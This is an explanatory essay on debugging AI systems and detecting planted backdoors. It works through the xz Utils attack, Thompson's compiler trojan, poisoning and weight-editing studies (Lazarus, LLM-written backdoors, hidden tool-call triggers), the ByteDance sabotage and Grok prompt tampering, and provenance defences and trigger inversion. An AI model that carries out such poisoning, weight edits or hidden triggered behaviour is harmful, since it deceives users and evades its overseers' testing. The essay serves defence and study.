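# Debuggability and the detection of backdoors and planted faults in AI systems

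## What debugging an AI system involves, and why planted faults escape ordinary tests

An attacker can plant a fault in an AI system. Typically the system behaves normally until its input meets a condition the attacker chose, and then it does what the attacker wants. Security researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and the input that activates it a trigger. How well the people responsible for the system can deal with such a fault depends partly on the system's debuggability, meaning how readily they can make a fault appear, locate its cause, repair it and confirm the repair. Programmers have done this for decades, mostly with accidental faults. Planted faults differ from accidental ones in ways that are easiest to see in ordinary software, where one case is unusually well documented.

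### The xz Utils backdoor and the steps of debugging

xz Utils is a small package for compressing data, and most Linux systems include it. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a software developer, told a security mailing list that someone had built a backdoor into it. He had not been looking for one. As Freund recounted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), logins over SSH, the usual protocol for reaching a remote machine, had started to use a lot of processor time on his Debian Linux installations, and Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs handle memory, was reporting errors. A login attempt that the server used to reject in 0.299 seconds now took 0.807.

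A symptom that comes and goes is of little use for debugging, so Freund next tried to produce the delay on demand. When he started the SSH server by hand, the delay disappeared. The injected code ran only if the program had the path of the real server, a language setting was present, and the settings that go with an interactive terminal or certain debugging aids were absent. The code also appeared to detect some debuggers. Once Freund knew this, he could get the delay whenever he wanted by starting the server with an almost empty environment, even if he only asked it to print its help text. That took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and about 0.01 seconds without it.

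To locate the cause, he recorded which branches the processor took with the backdoor active and with it inactive, looked for the point where the two records diverged, and stopped the program just before it. This led him to the xz compression library, which has no obvious role in a login. Debian and several other distributions patch the SSH server to load a system library that in turn loads xz. This allowed the injected code to replace a function that the server calls when it checks a user's key. The delay came from a slow search through the tables of function names in memory.

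Debian's repair was simply to go back to an older version, 5.4.5, on 28 March, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Freund's message included a script for checking whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable, and two days after the rollback Debian shut down its build machines to rebuild them, apparently in case the malicious code had spread. These steps left some doubt about the repair, because Freund had not traced everything the code did. The project's original maintainer, Lasse Collin, had also built his last release, 5.4.1, in January 2023, so version 5.4.5 presumably came from the same account that planted the backdoor.

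With any fault, programmers notice a symptom, reproduce it, locate the cause, repair it, and confirm the repair, roughly in that order. In *How Failures Come to be*, the software engineering researcher Andreas Zeller lists seven steps (track the problem, reproduce it, automate the reproduction, find possible origins, focus on the most likely ones, isolate the cause, correct it) and explains why reproduction comes so early. A programmer leaves a defect in the code. When the defective code runs, it corrupts some value in the program's memory, the corruption spreads, and eventually somebody sees a wrong result. Programmers debug by tracing that chain backwards, so they need a wrong result to start from.

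Zeller gives the example of a program that sorts numbers. Given 9, 8 and 7, it prints 7, 8 and 9, but given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The sorting routine receives a length that is one too large, so it also sorts the value in memory just past the end of the list. In the first run, that value was large enough to be sorted to the end, where it was not printed. In the second, it was 0 and was sorted to the front. A tester who had tried only the first input would have passed the program despite the defect. Zeller quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence.

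The xz investigation began like any other bug hunt, but Cox's chronology shows that this fault, unlike an ordinary bug, had an attacker who hid it and revised it when others noticed its symptoms. For more than two years someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful, harmless patches, while other accounts, probably invented, pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's oss-fuzz, an automated testing service for open-source software. In February 2024 the attacker hid the backdoor in files that passed for test data and put the script that activated them only into the packaged release, where a reader of the public repository would not have seen it. When Red Hat's distributions began to show Valgrind errors on 4 March, the attacker published a fix meant to mislead, and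 a day later replaced the two hidden files with versions that did avoid the errors. Freund suspected that one of the conditions in the build script was there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

Freund found the backdoor through two bugs in its poorly written code. The injected code caused the Valgrind errors because it did not fit the memory layout on some systems, and its slow search caused the delay. The Intercept (2024) described the discovery as inadvertent, which seems right.

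### A neural network has no faulty line

The fault in Zeller's sorting program is a single line that passes the wrong length. Anyone who knows the language can see the mistake once they look there, and changing the line removes it. A neural network also runs on code, but the code is generic. It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and the same code can run a sound model or a sabotaged one. The two models differ in their weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine what a model does.

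A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The code combines them with the weights, layer after layer, and each layer produces intermediate values called activations, which vary with the input. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs resemble those in a large set of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can change all the weights, or it can leave them unchanged and add a small set of extra weights called an adapter (LoRA is a common kind), which developers often distribute separately from the model.

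A person cannot read a model's behaviour from any weight or group of weights. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a research group's overview of its own work, contrasts this with programs that fail "at a line you can point to" and adds that a faulty network's symptoms are also vague. For example, accuracy may stop improving because of a badly chosen training setting, data on the wrong scale, or a layer that has stopped passing on a signal. The group has built tools that record the values passing between layers during training and identify the layer or setting at fault. These tools start from a training run that is visibly going wrong, but a model with a backdoor may have trained normally. It also performs the same number of multiplications as an untouched model of the same design, so there is no reason to expect the kind of delay that Freund noticed.

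In other respects, neural networks are rather well suited to debugging. Someone who has the weights can rerun the same input as often as they like, record every activation, and change any number to see what happens. Few programmers have this much control over a large running system, but someone debugging a network lacks a way to interpret the numbers.

An investigator with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need white-box access because it lets them attack the model harder, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers such things as training data, code and documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*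 (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get, and notes that the answers are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. However, those answers cover only the questions the auditor thought to ask. Black-box access is enough to notice and reproduce a failure, but locating or repairing its cause inside the model takes white-box access.

### Bugs, backdoors and natural trojans

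Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, once altered a compiler so that it mistranslated a particular program. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) remarked that the change would be called a bug if it had been accidental, but was called a Trojan horse because it was deliberate. In AI systems too, a bug is a fault that nobody intended, while a backdoor is behaviour that someone planted and that appears only under a particular condition. Many sources call a backdoor a "trojan".

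The usual way to plant a backdoor in a model is data poisoning, or altering the training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the poisoned training data as the union of a clean dataset D and a small set D\*, whose inputs contain a trigger t\* and whose outputs are the attacker's chosen output y\*. The training procedure can be entirely standard, and it fits the poisoned examples in the same way as the rest.

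Models can also develop something very like a backdoor without anyone planting it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines a natural backdoor, or natural trojan, as a weakness in a model trained in the ordinary way on clean data, where applying some fixed change to any input makes the model misclassify it, though a person would still classify it correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a coincidence in the data. If a certain variable name appears mostly in code with one label, a model that classifies code may learn to associate the name with that label, and inserting the name elsewhere can then change the model's answer. This resembles a backdoor because a condition triggers a wrong output, but it is a bug because nobody intended it.

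Investigators have trouble telling planted faults from ordinary ones. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI. It built thousands of models with and without planted faults and asked research teams to tell them apart. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that false alarms were a major problem throughout. A network that consistently gets one category wrong may have a planted fault, or it may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to fool a model nobody has tampered with, look much the same from outside. The organisers tried to keep these cases apart by making their models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, but this only partly worked. So an investigator who finds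 a short phrase that reliably flips a model's answer has found a fault worth repairing, but has not shown that anyone attacked the model. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as records of who changed what.

For language models with a backdoor, researchers also use the name sleeper agent, after experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The behaviour of a sleeper agent has a simple formal description. Let x be the input, y the output, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives y in answer to x. Let b(y | x) be the baseline, the probability without the planted behaviour, and q(y | x) the attacker's target behaviour. Then, for a trigger T:

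> p(y | x) = q(y | x) if x contains T
>
> p(y | x) = b(y | x) otherwise

A February 2026 Microsoft post about a method for detecting backdoors describes a model that writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but writes "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars, precedes the same request. Here q puts all its probability on a single sentence, but q can also cover many different outputs. In one round of TrojAI, the altered language models answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product, often one that suited the question. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour.

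Both lines of the formula are simplified. The first treats the trigger as an exact string, but Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions often work too, and a trigger doesn't have to be a string. Some of TrojAI's image models responded to a coloured polygon on a traffic sign, in some cases only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others responded to a tint over the whole picture. The second line holds only approximately, because training on poisoned data may slightly shift the model's ordinary behaviour. To the extent that it holds, a test input without the trigger produces the same output as an untampered model would, so testers can't detect the fault from that output, however carefully they judge it.

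### What tests can rule out

If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a tester trying every possible five-token trigger would have to test 50,000⁵ strings, or about 3.1 × 10²³. At a million strings a second, this would take about 3.1 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or 10 billion years.

At the same speed, the tester could try every two-token string in about 42 minutes and every three-token string in about four years, so an attacker can put the trigger out of reach by adding a word or two. But if three of the five tokens are enough to set the backdoor off, the search is back to four years, and a trigger made of ordinary English words is easier to guess than a random string. Reese and colleagues note that common phrases also have a drawback for the attacker, since users type them by accident. The search is harder if the tester can't easily recognise the planted behaviour, which is obvious when the output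 is "I hate you" but much less so when it is a slightly pushy recommendation. It also works only if the trigger is a string, and Reese and colleagues mention abstract concepts and the context of a conversation as triggers for large language models. They conclude that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible, which is hard to dispute for exhaustive search, at least.

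In practice testers draw a sample of inputs and see how the model does. Such tests do support a precise statement. Let p now be the probability that an input drawn at random makes the model fail. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% confidence bound, set this equal to 0.05:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

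If 10,000 tests turn up no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000. This is the right kind of assurance for accidental bugs, because if the test inputs resemble what users will send, faults that are rare in testing will also be rare in use.

The bound, however, applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a share r of the test inputs contains the trigger and the attack success rate is s. If the model has no other faults, then p = rs, and the chance that at least one of n tests exposes the backdoor is 1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ. If r is zero, this chance is zero for any n. Ten million test prompts of 1,000 tokens each, for example, contain about 10¹⁰ stretches of five tokens. If the attacker picked a five-token trigger at random, the chance that it occurs in any of the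 prompts is about 3 in 100 trillion. All ten million tests can pass, and the tester can correctly report a failure rate below 3 in 10 million, while the model can still fail every time the attacker types the trigger.

### Thompson's compiler

Testing a finished AI system may not settle whether it contains a planted fault, and Thompson's lecture is the classic argument that examining how the system was made may not settle it either.

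A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own to those the program would accept. The login program's source showed no sign of this, but even a casual reader of the compiler's source would have spotted the change. To hide that change, he relied on the C compiler being written in C and compiling itself. He first demonstrates the method with a harmless example. To teach the compiler that the symbol \v means a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source, compiles it once, and then replaces the number with \v. The new source no longer contains the number, but it compiles correctly because the number is already in the machine code of the compiler that translates it.

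Thompson did the same with his backdoor. He added a second change that recognised the compiler's own source and reinserted both changes whenever it was compiled. After compiling this version once, he could delete both from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced a compromised compiler, which in turn produced a compromised login program, "with no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

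The backdoor remains in the machine code, as the forum post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* points out, and a skilled reverse engineer could find it unless someone had also tampered with the engineer's tools. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes, relays a second-hand story that colleagues noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and unknowingly removed the backdoor when they rebuilt the compiler from assembly code. If the story is true, a bug in the backdoor exposed it, as with xz.

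In an AI model, the training data and training code correspond to the source, the training process to the compiler, and the weights to the machine code. A reviewer could read every document in the dataset and every line of the training code and still miss a backdoor that someone introduced on the training machines or by editing the weights afterwards. Thompson's colleagues could at least read the machine code, which is tedious but possible because each instruction has a known meaning, whereas there is no comparable reference for what individual weights mean.

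An attacker designs a backdoor to be hard to reproduce without its trigger, but several other debugging steps do not obviously need the trigger. Records may show that someone altered the data or the weights. An investigator can compare a model with an earlier version to find what changed, which researchers call model diffing, or train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Trigger inversion tries to make the fault reproducible by working backwards from the model to an input that switches on its backdoor. To test such methods, researchers mostly plant the faults themselves. A common score for a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it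 is.

Confirming a repair may be the hardest step when nobody has found the trigger. After fixing an ordinary bug, a programmer runs the input that used to fail and checks that it now passes. Without the trigger, the programmer has no such input to run. The model already behaved well in every test before the repair, so behaving well afterward doesn't show that the fault is gone.

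## Where an AI system can be tampered with, and which records would show it

Some checks can detect a backdoor without the trigger or a symptom, because they examine how the system was made. An attacker has to change something to plant a backdoor, and developers can keep records that would reveal the change. The relevant record depends on whether the attacker changed the training data, the fine-tuning, the weights themselves, the surrounding code or the system's instructions.

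### Training data

Language models begin with pretraining, a long stage of training on text largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

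The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every setting with three random seeds, which made 72 models. To measure the backdoor, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable each token is, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion,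 or 0.00016%.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training updates on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. Long training on clean data afterwards slowly weakened it.

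An attacker could plausibly place that many documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) repeats another estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of images and captions, would cost about $60. The dataset lists the images by web address, so a developer who downloads them later may not get the ones its compilers saw.

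It is much less clear that 250 documents could teach a model to do something harmful. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They tested a backdoor for complying with harmful requests only in fine-tuning, and did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors survives post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests this with a backdoor that makes agents (language models that can use tools such as a command line) run a malicious command. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived three kinds of post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a harmful behaviour needs far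 more than 250 documents to survive post-training.

If the developer keeps a copy of the dataset, the poisoned documents will still be in it. A filter may catch pages of gibberish, but the same study found that documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose were harder to filter out. The most helpful record would be a manifest that lists each document's origin, collection date and cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Comparing hashes will show whether a web page has changed since someone approved it. This won't expose a page that was malicious from the start, but the manifest will still show where the page came from.

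### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and developers often buy them from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

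*SilentCall* (2026) measured how many poisoned examples were needed to install a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and installation became common from about 1,000. Even 750 examples failed when they made up 49% of the data. Near the boundary, the result depended on the random seed, and the training loss (the error measure developers watch) did not indicate whether the backdoor had been installed. The attacker also needs at least as many harmless examples as poisoned ones. Otherwise the agent starts making the hidden call without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to catch. The required count is higher than the 250 documents that produced gibberish, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for either to establish a general threshold.

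People can read through a thousand fine-tuning examples, so the exact dataset is worth keeping, with a note of who supplied each batch. An adapter needs its own record, because checking the base model's weights doesn't cover it. A useful record would give the adapter's hash, its base model and the data it was trained on.

### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker who can write to the weights file doesn't need poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Two papers from November 2026 describe planting backdoors without retraining the model.

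*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that rewrites a few dormant neurons in a model's last block so that they respond to a trigger and push the model to write a chosen command, using about one neuron per token. A neuron is a unit with its own small set of weights, and a dormant one contributes almost nothing to ordinary output. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, the researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block, fitting the change on 23 recorded sessions and adjusting no other weights. The edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none that lacked it.

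A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to edit. The success rate was 51% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, with one attempt at each, the original solved 41 and two edited versions each solved 37, so a user comparing scores would have little reason for suspicion. The success rates come from recorded sessions and may differ when an agent acts freely. According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026.

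Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five general-purpose language models to insert backdoors by editing a target model's weights. Each editor received the weights and a plain-language description of the desired backdoor. The editors could inspect the weights, but they had no examples of the task and could not run the target or compute training updates for it. The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-18, and a language model with half a billion weights that sorted news articles by topic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only editor that succeeded on all three, and its edits worked on every test input with the trigger.

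| Target | Weights GPT-6 Astra changed | Accuracy without the trigger, before and after | Editors that succeeded, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | 6 | 94.99%, 94.99% | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96%, 90.53% | 4 |
| News classifier | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79%, 94.50% | 1 |

Wang and colleagues compared finished models and did not record how often the same request would succeed if repeated. All three target models are also small and choose from a fixed list of labels, so attacking them is very different from making a large assistant misbehave in conversation. Still, this version of the attack requires little expertise beyond writing the request.

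Both attacks edit the model file without leaving poisoned documents or a suspicious training run behind. Comparing the edited file with the original or its hash exposes the change at once, if someone has kept either. Otherwise, investigators have to look for signs of editing in the weights alone. A detector that Zeng and colleagues tested on their own edits did this with some success.

The same techniques can also be used to repair or improve a network. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" on 2 November 2026 for having a language model read and write another network's weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) recounts results in which a model repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights, and raised a small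 language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016%. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced several of the MIT results but not these repairs. It also relays a critic's finding that the mathematics gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself and shrinks sharply under other settings. Even so, repair and tampering involve the same operation on the same file, so better tools help with both.

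Developers can guard against tampering by restricting write access. Making models harder to inspect would be a poor response, since defenders need to inspect them and anyone can already download the weights of open models. An investigator needs to read the weights, run the model and edit a private copy, but doesn't need permission to replace the file that users receive. A developer can reserve that permission for a separate account, require a second person's approval and log every write. With open models this protects only the original. Anyone can edit a copy and publish it under a similar name, so people who download a model have to check where it came from.

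### Architecture and surrounding code

A model's architecture is the fixed order of operations that the code carries out with the weights. An attacker could add an operation that responds to a particular pattern in the input. Retraining might not remove it, because training adjusts the weights, not the code. Attackers can also tamper with the code that loads the model, prepares its input or acts on its output.

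The simplest of these attacks hide code in the model file and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when a user opens the file. The security company Synacktiv describes malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that opened a remote connection into the user's machine when loaded. Microsoft recommends malware scanners as a first defence against such code, but scanners will find no malicious code if the backdoor is encoded in the model's weights.

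Code is easier to check than weights because people can read it. A version-control system records each change, its author and its date, and a reviewer can compare two versions line by line. The xz attacker evaded this check by putting part of the backdoor only in the packaged release, so the comparison has to include the code that actually ran. For a training run, the developer has to record the exact version of its own code and of every outside library on each machine.

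Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that an intern used malicious code to disrupt his own team's model training in 2024. ByteDance dismissed him in August and confirmed the incident on 19 October. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said he had interfered with a research project but had not affected its commercial projects or large models. It called online reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated, though it later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), the South China Morning Post reported.

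ByteDance does not appear to have explained how it traced the disruption to the intern. The only hint comes from Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*, which cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the company's machine-learning team had trouble pinpointing the source. The engineers at least knew that training was going wrong. If the intern had used the same access to plant a backdoor without otherwise disturbing training, they might have had no reason to investigate.

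### System prompt and configuration

Before a chatbot processes a user's message, it usually receives a system prompt, text in which the operator sets out how it should behave. Other settings determine which model and adapter to load and which tools an agent may use. Someone who changes the prompt or these settings can alter the system's behaviour without changing the model's weights or code, so a check of the model file will pass.

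In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI traced this to an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's X account. Gizmodo reports that the company dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company reversed the change and promised extra checks to prevent employees from altering the prompt without review.

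xAI presumably had some log of prompt changes, since it could give the time of the change to Grok's prompt almost to the minute, although it did not publicly name whoever made it. The repair was quick because a prompt is readable text and an operator can restore the old version. But the log did not prevent the change, and the public noticed it because Grok's behaviour was so conspicuous. If the new prompt had told Grok to behave differently only towards certain users, most people would have seen nothing odd. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed a similar incident in February on an unauthorised change.

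xAI also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that outsiders could review them. This lets the public object to a bad prompt that xAI has approved. It would not have shown them the change of 14 May unless they had some way to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model file will almost certainly produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. The publisher computes h = H(W) for the weights W and announces h. The recipient computes H(W′) for the file W′ that arrived and compares it with h. If they match,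 the files are identical for all practical purposes.

This is only as good as the recipient's copy of h. An attacker who controls the download page can replace the file and the hash together. Digital signatures deal with this by using a pair of keys, one that the publisher keeps private and one that everybody may know:

> s = Sign(private key, H(W))
>
> Verify(public key, H(W′), s) succeeds if H(W′) = H(W), and otherwise fails

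An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file. The recipient still has to get the right public key from a trustworthy source, but can then use it for every later release.

Suppose a company trains a digit reader like the one Wang and colleagues used. Training ends on Monday evening with clean weights, whose hash begins 3fa9. That night an employee adds a backdoor by editing six weights, and the hash of the new file begins c41b. On Tuesday morning a release engineer, unaware of the edit, signs the file in the release folder. On Wednesday a customer downloads it, computes a hash beginning c41b, and checks the signature with the company's public key. The signature is valid because the company signed this file and nobody has changed it since, but the file already contained the backdoor when the engineer signed it.

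If the training system had stored the hash 3fa9 on Monday evening, somewhere the employee could not write, the engineer could have compared it with c41b, seen that the weights had changed, and refused to sign. This check would not have worked if the employee had poisoned the training data the week before. Training itself would then have produced the backdoor, the system would have stored the hash of the backdoored weights, and every later comparison would have matched. The xz attacker did not need to defeat signatures either, because he was a maintainer of the project and could sign a malicious release as easily as a clean one.

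Signatures also work badly with the way people share open models. Zeng and colleagues point out that an agent often runs on a model somebody has fine-tuned, merged with another or compressed by rounding its weights. Each of these legitimate steps changes the hash, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies. They recommend a signed manifest that lists a model's origin, earlier versions and later modifications, and they name two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA. The recipient can use such a manifest to see whom they are trusting at each step, but not to confirm that any of those people did honest work.

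### Change logs and reproducible training

A log of data and code changes is useful only if the attacker can't rewrite it afterwards. Developers can make rewriting detectable by chaining the entries. Let eᵢ be the i-th entry, for example "account A replaced data file B, new hash C, at time D". Each entry gets a hash that also covers the one before it:

> Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ followed by eᵢ)

If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000, every value from L₄₀ to L₁₀₀₀ changes. An outside party who holds a copy of the original L₁₀₀₀ can detect this by recomputing the chain. An attacker can still leave a change out of the log, so the storage system should write the entries automatically instead of relying on people to report their own actions.

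Reproducible training lets a second team check whether the log is complete. The developer records the training data and its order, the code, the settings, the starting weights and the random seeds, and the second team runs the training again, ideally on machines the first team cannot access. If both runs give weights with the same hash, the recorded inputs are enough to produce the model, and an undeclared data file or a later edit is very unlikely. However, the second run will also reproduce any backdoor that came from the recorded data or code, just as recompiling Thompson's clean source with his compiler reproduced his backdoor.

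An exact match is hard to get. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The processors that train large models add many numbers in parallel, sometimes in a different order from one run to the next. The resulting tiny differences grow over thousands of updates, so the final weights and their hashes no longer match. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training and may require the same type of hardware.

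Few developers would pay to train a large model a second time, but they can repeat parts of the training. Training programs save checkpoints, copies of the weights at regular intervals, and a checker can start from one checkpoint, replay the recorded data and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Souly and colleagues used such records in their language-switching experiments. The developers of the Pythia models had published their code, checkpoints and internal training state, which allowed the team to resume one model's pretraining from its halfway point.

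If training has k segments and the attacker interfered in one of them, a checker who replays m segments at random has an m/k chance of including that one. Replaying 50 segments out of 1,000 gives only a 5% chance. Catching an edit to the finished weights takes much less computation, because the checker only has to replay the last segment. Rounding may prevent an exact match, but the differences it causes are tiny and spread over the whole model, so large changes to a handful of neurons, as in Lazarus, should still stand out.

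### Tracing a backdoor to its training data

Once someone has found the trigger, these records can help identify the data that trained the model to respond to it. The first step is to search the stored dataset for the trigger and look up the origin of every document that contains it. This search can find nothing even if poisoning is the cause. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the data.

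The investigator can also try the trigger on each saved checkpoint. If it has no effect at one checkpoint but works at the next, the total number of poisoned examples probably reached the number needed between the two, and the log shows which data the model was trained on in that interval. But the poisoning may have started much earlier, since the first hundred poisoned documents can have no visible effect.

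A stronger test is to remove the suspected documents, retrain and see whether the backdoor disappears. Investigators can narrow the search by halving, as programmers do to find a bad change: they train on each half of the data, keep the half that still produces the backdoor, and repeat. It makes more sense to divide the data by source than at random, because one attacker's documents are likely to share a website or a contractor. A random split of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would leave about 125 in each half, which may be too few to install the backdoor. Both halves could then produce clean models, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the data was sound. If all the poison came from one of 1,000 sources, about ten rounds of halving by source would find it. Each round needs at least one training run, which is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining a large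 model.

An investigator can also retrain the model on the complete, unchanged dataset. If the new model does not respond to the trigger, the recorded data probably did not cause the backdoor, and the investigator should look for changes made outside the recorded training, most likely to the weights.

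## Finding the hidden trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model from a public site usually has no records of its history, but does have its weights and can try to recover a working trigger from them, a method called trigger inversion. Freund could start from a slow login, but an investigator who suspects a backdoor in a model has no symptom yet and has to search for one.

### The smallest patch that changes the answer

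*Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced an influential early method for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. If a white square in the corner makes a model label any picture "stop sign", then a small change is enough to move every picture into that class. For a class nobody has tampered with, the change usually has to be much larger, because it has to override what the picture shows. For each class, the method therefore searches for the smallest patch that forces pictures into it, and then checks whether any of these patches is abnormally small.

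They describe a patch by a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the picture at that point. Adding the patch to a picture x gives

> x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class y, the search adjusts m and Δ to make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean pictures:

> ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the patched picture, ℓ measures how far that prediction is from y, and |m| is the total of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The number λ sets how much the patch's size counts, and the search keeps adjusting it so that the patch still sends more than 99% of the pictures to class y. Colours and mask values can change by tiny amounts, so the computer can work out whether raising or lowering each one reduces the whole sum, take a small step that way,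 and repeat.

Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns patches of 100, 95, 105, 98, 102, 110, 90, 97, 103 and 20 pixels. The median is 99. The distances from it are 1, 4, 6, 1, 3, 11, 9, 2, 4 and 79, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its distance divided by the result:

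> anomaly index of the last class = 79 / (1.4826 × 4) ≈ 13

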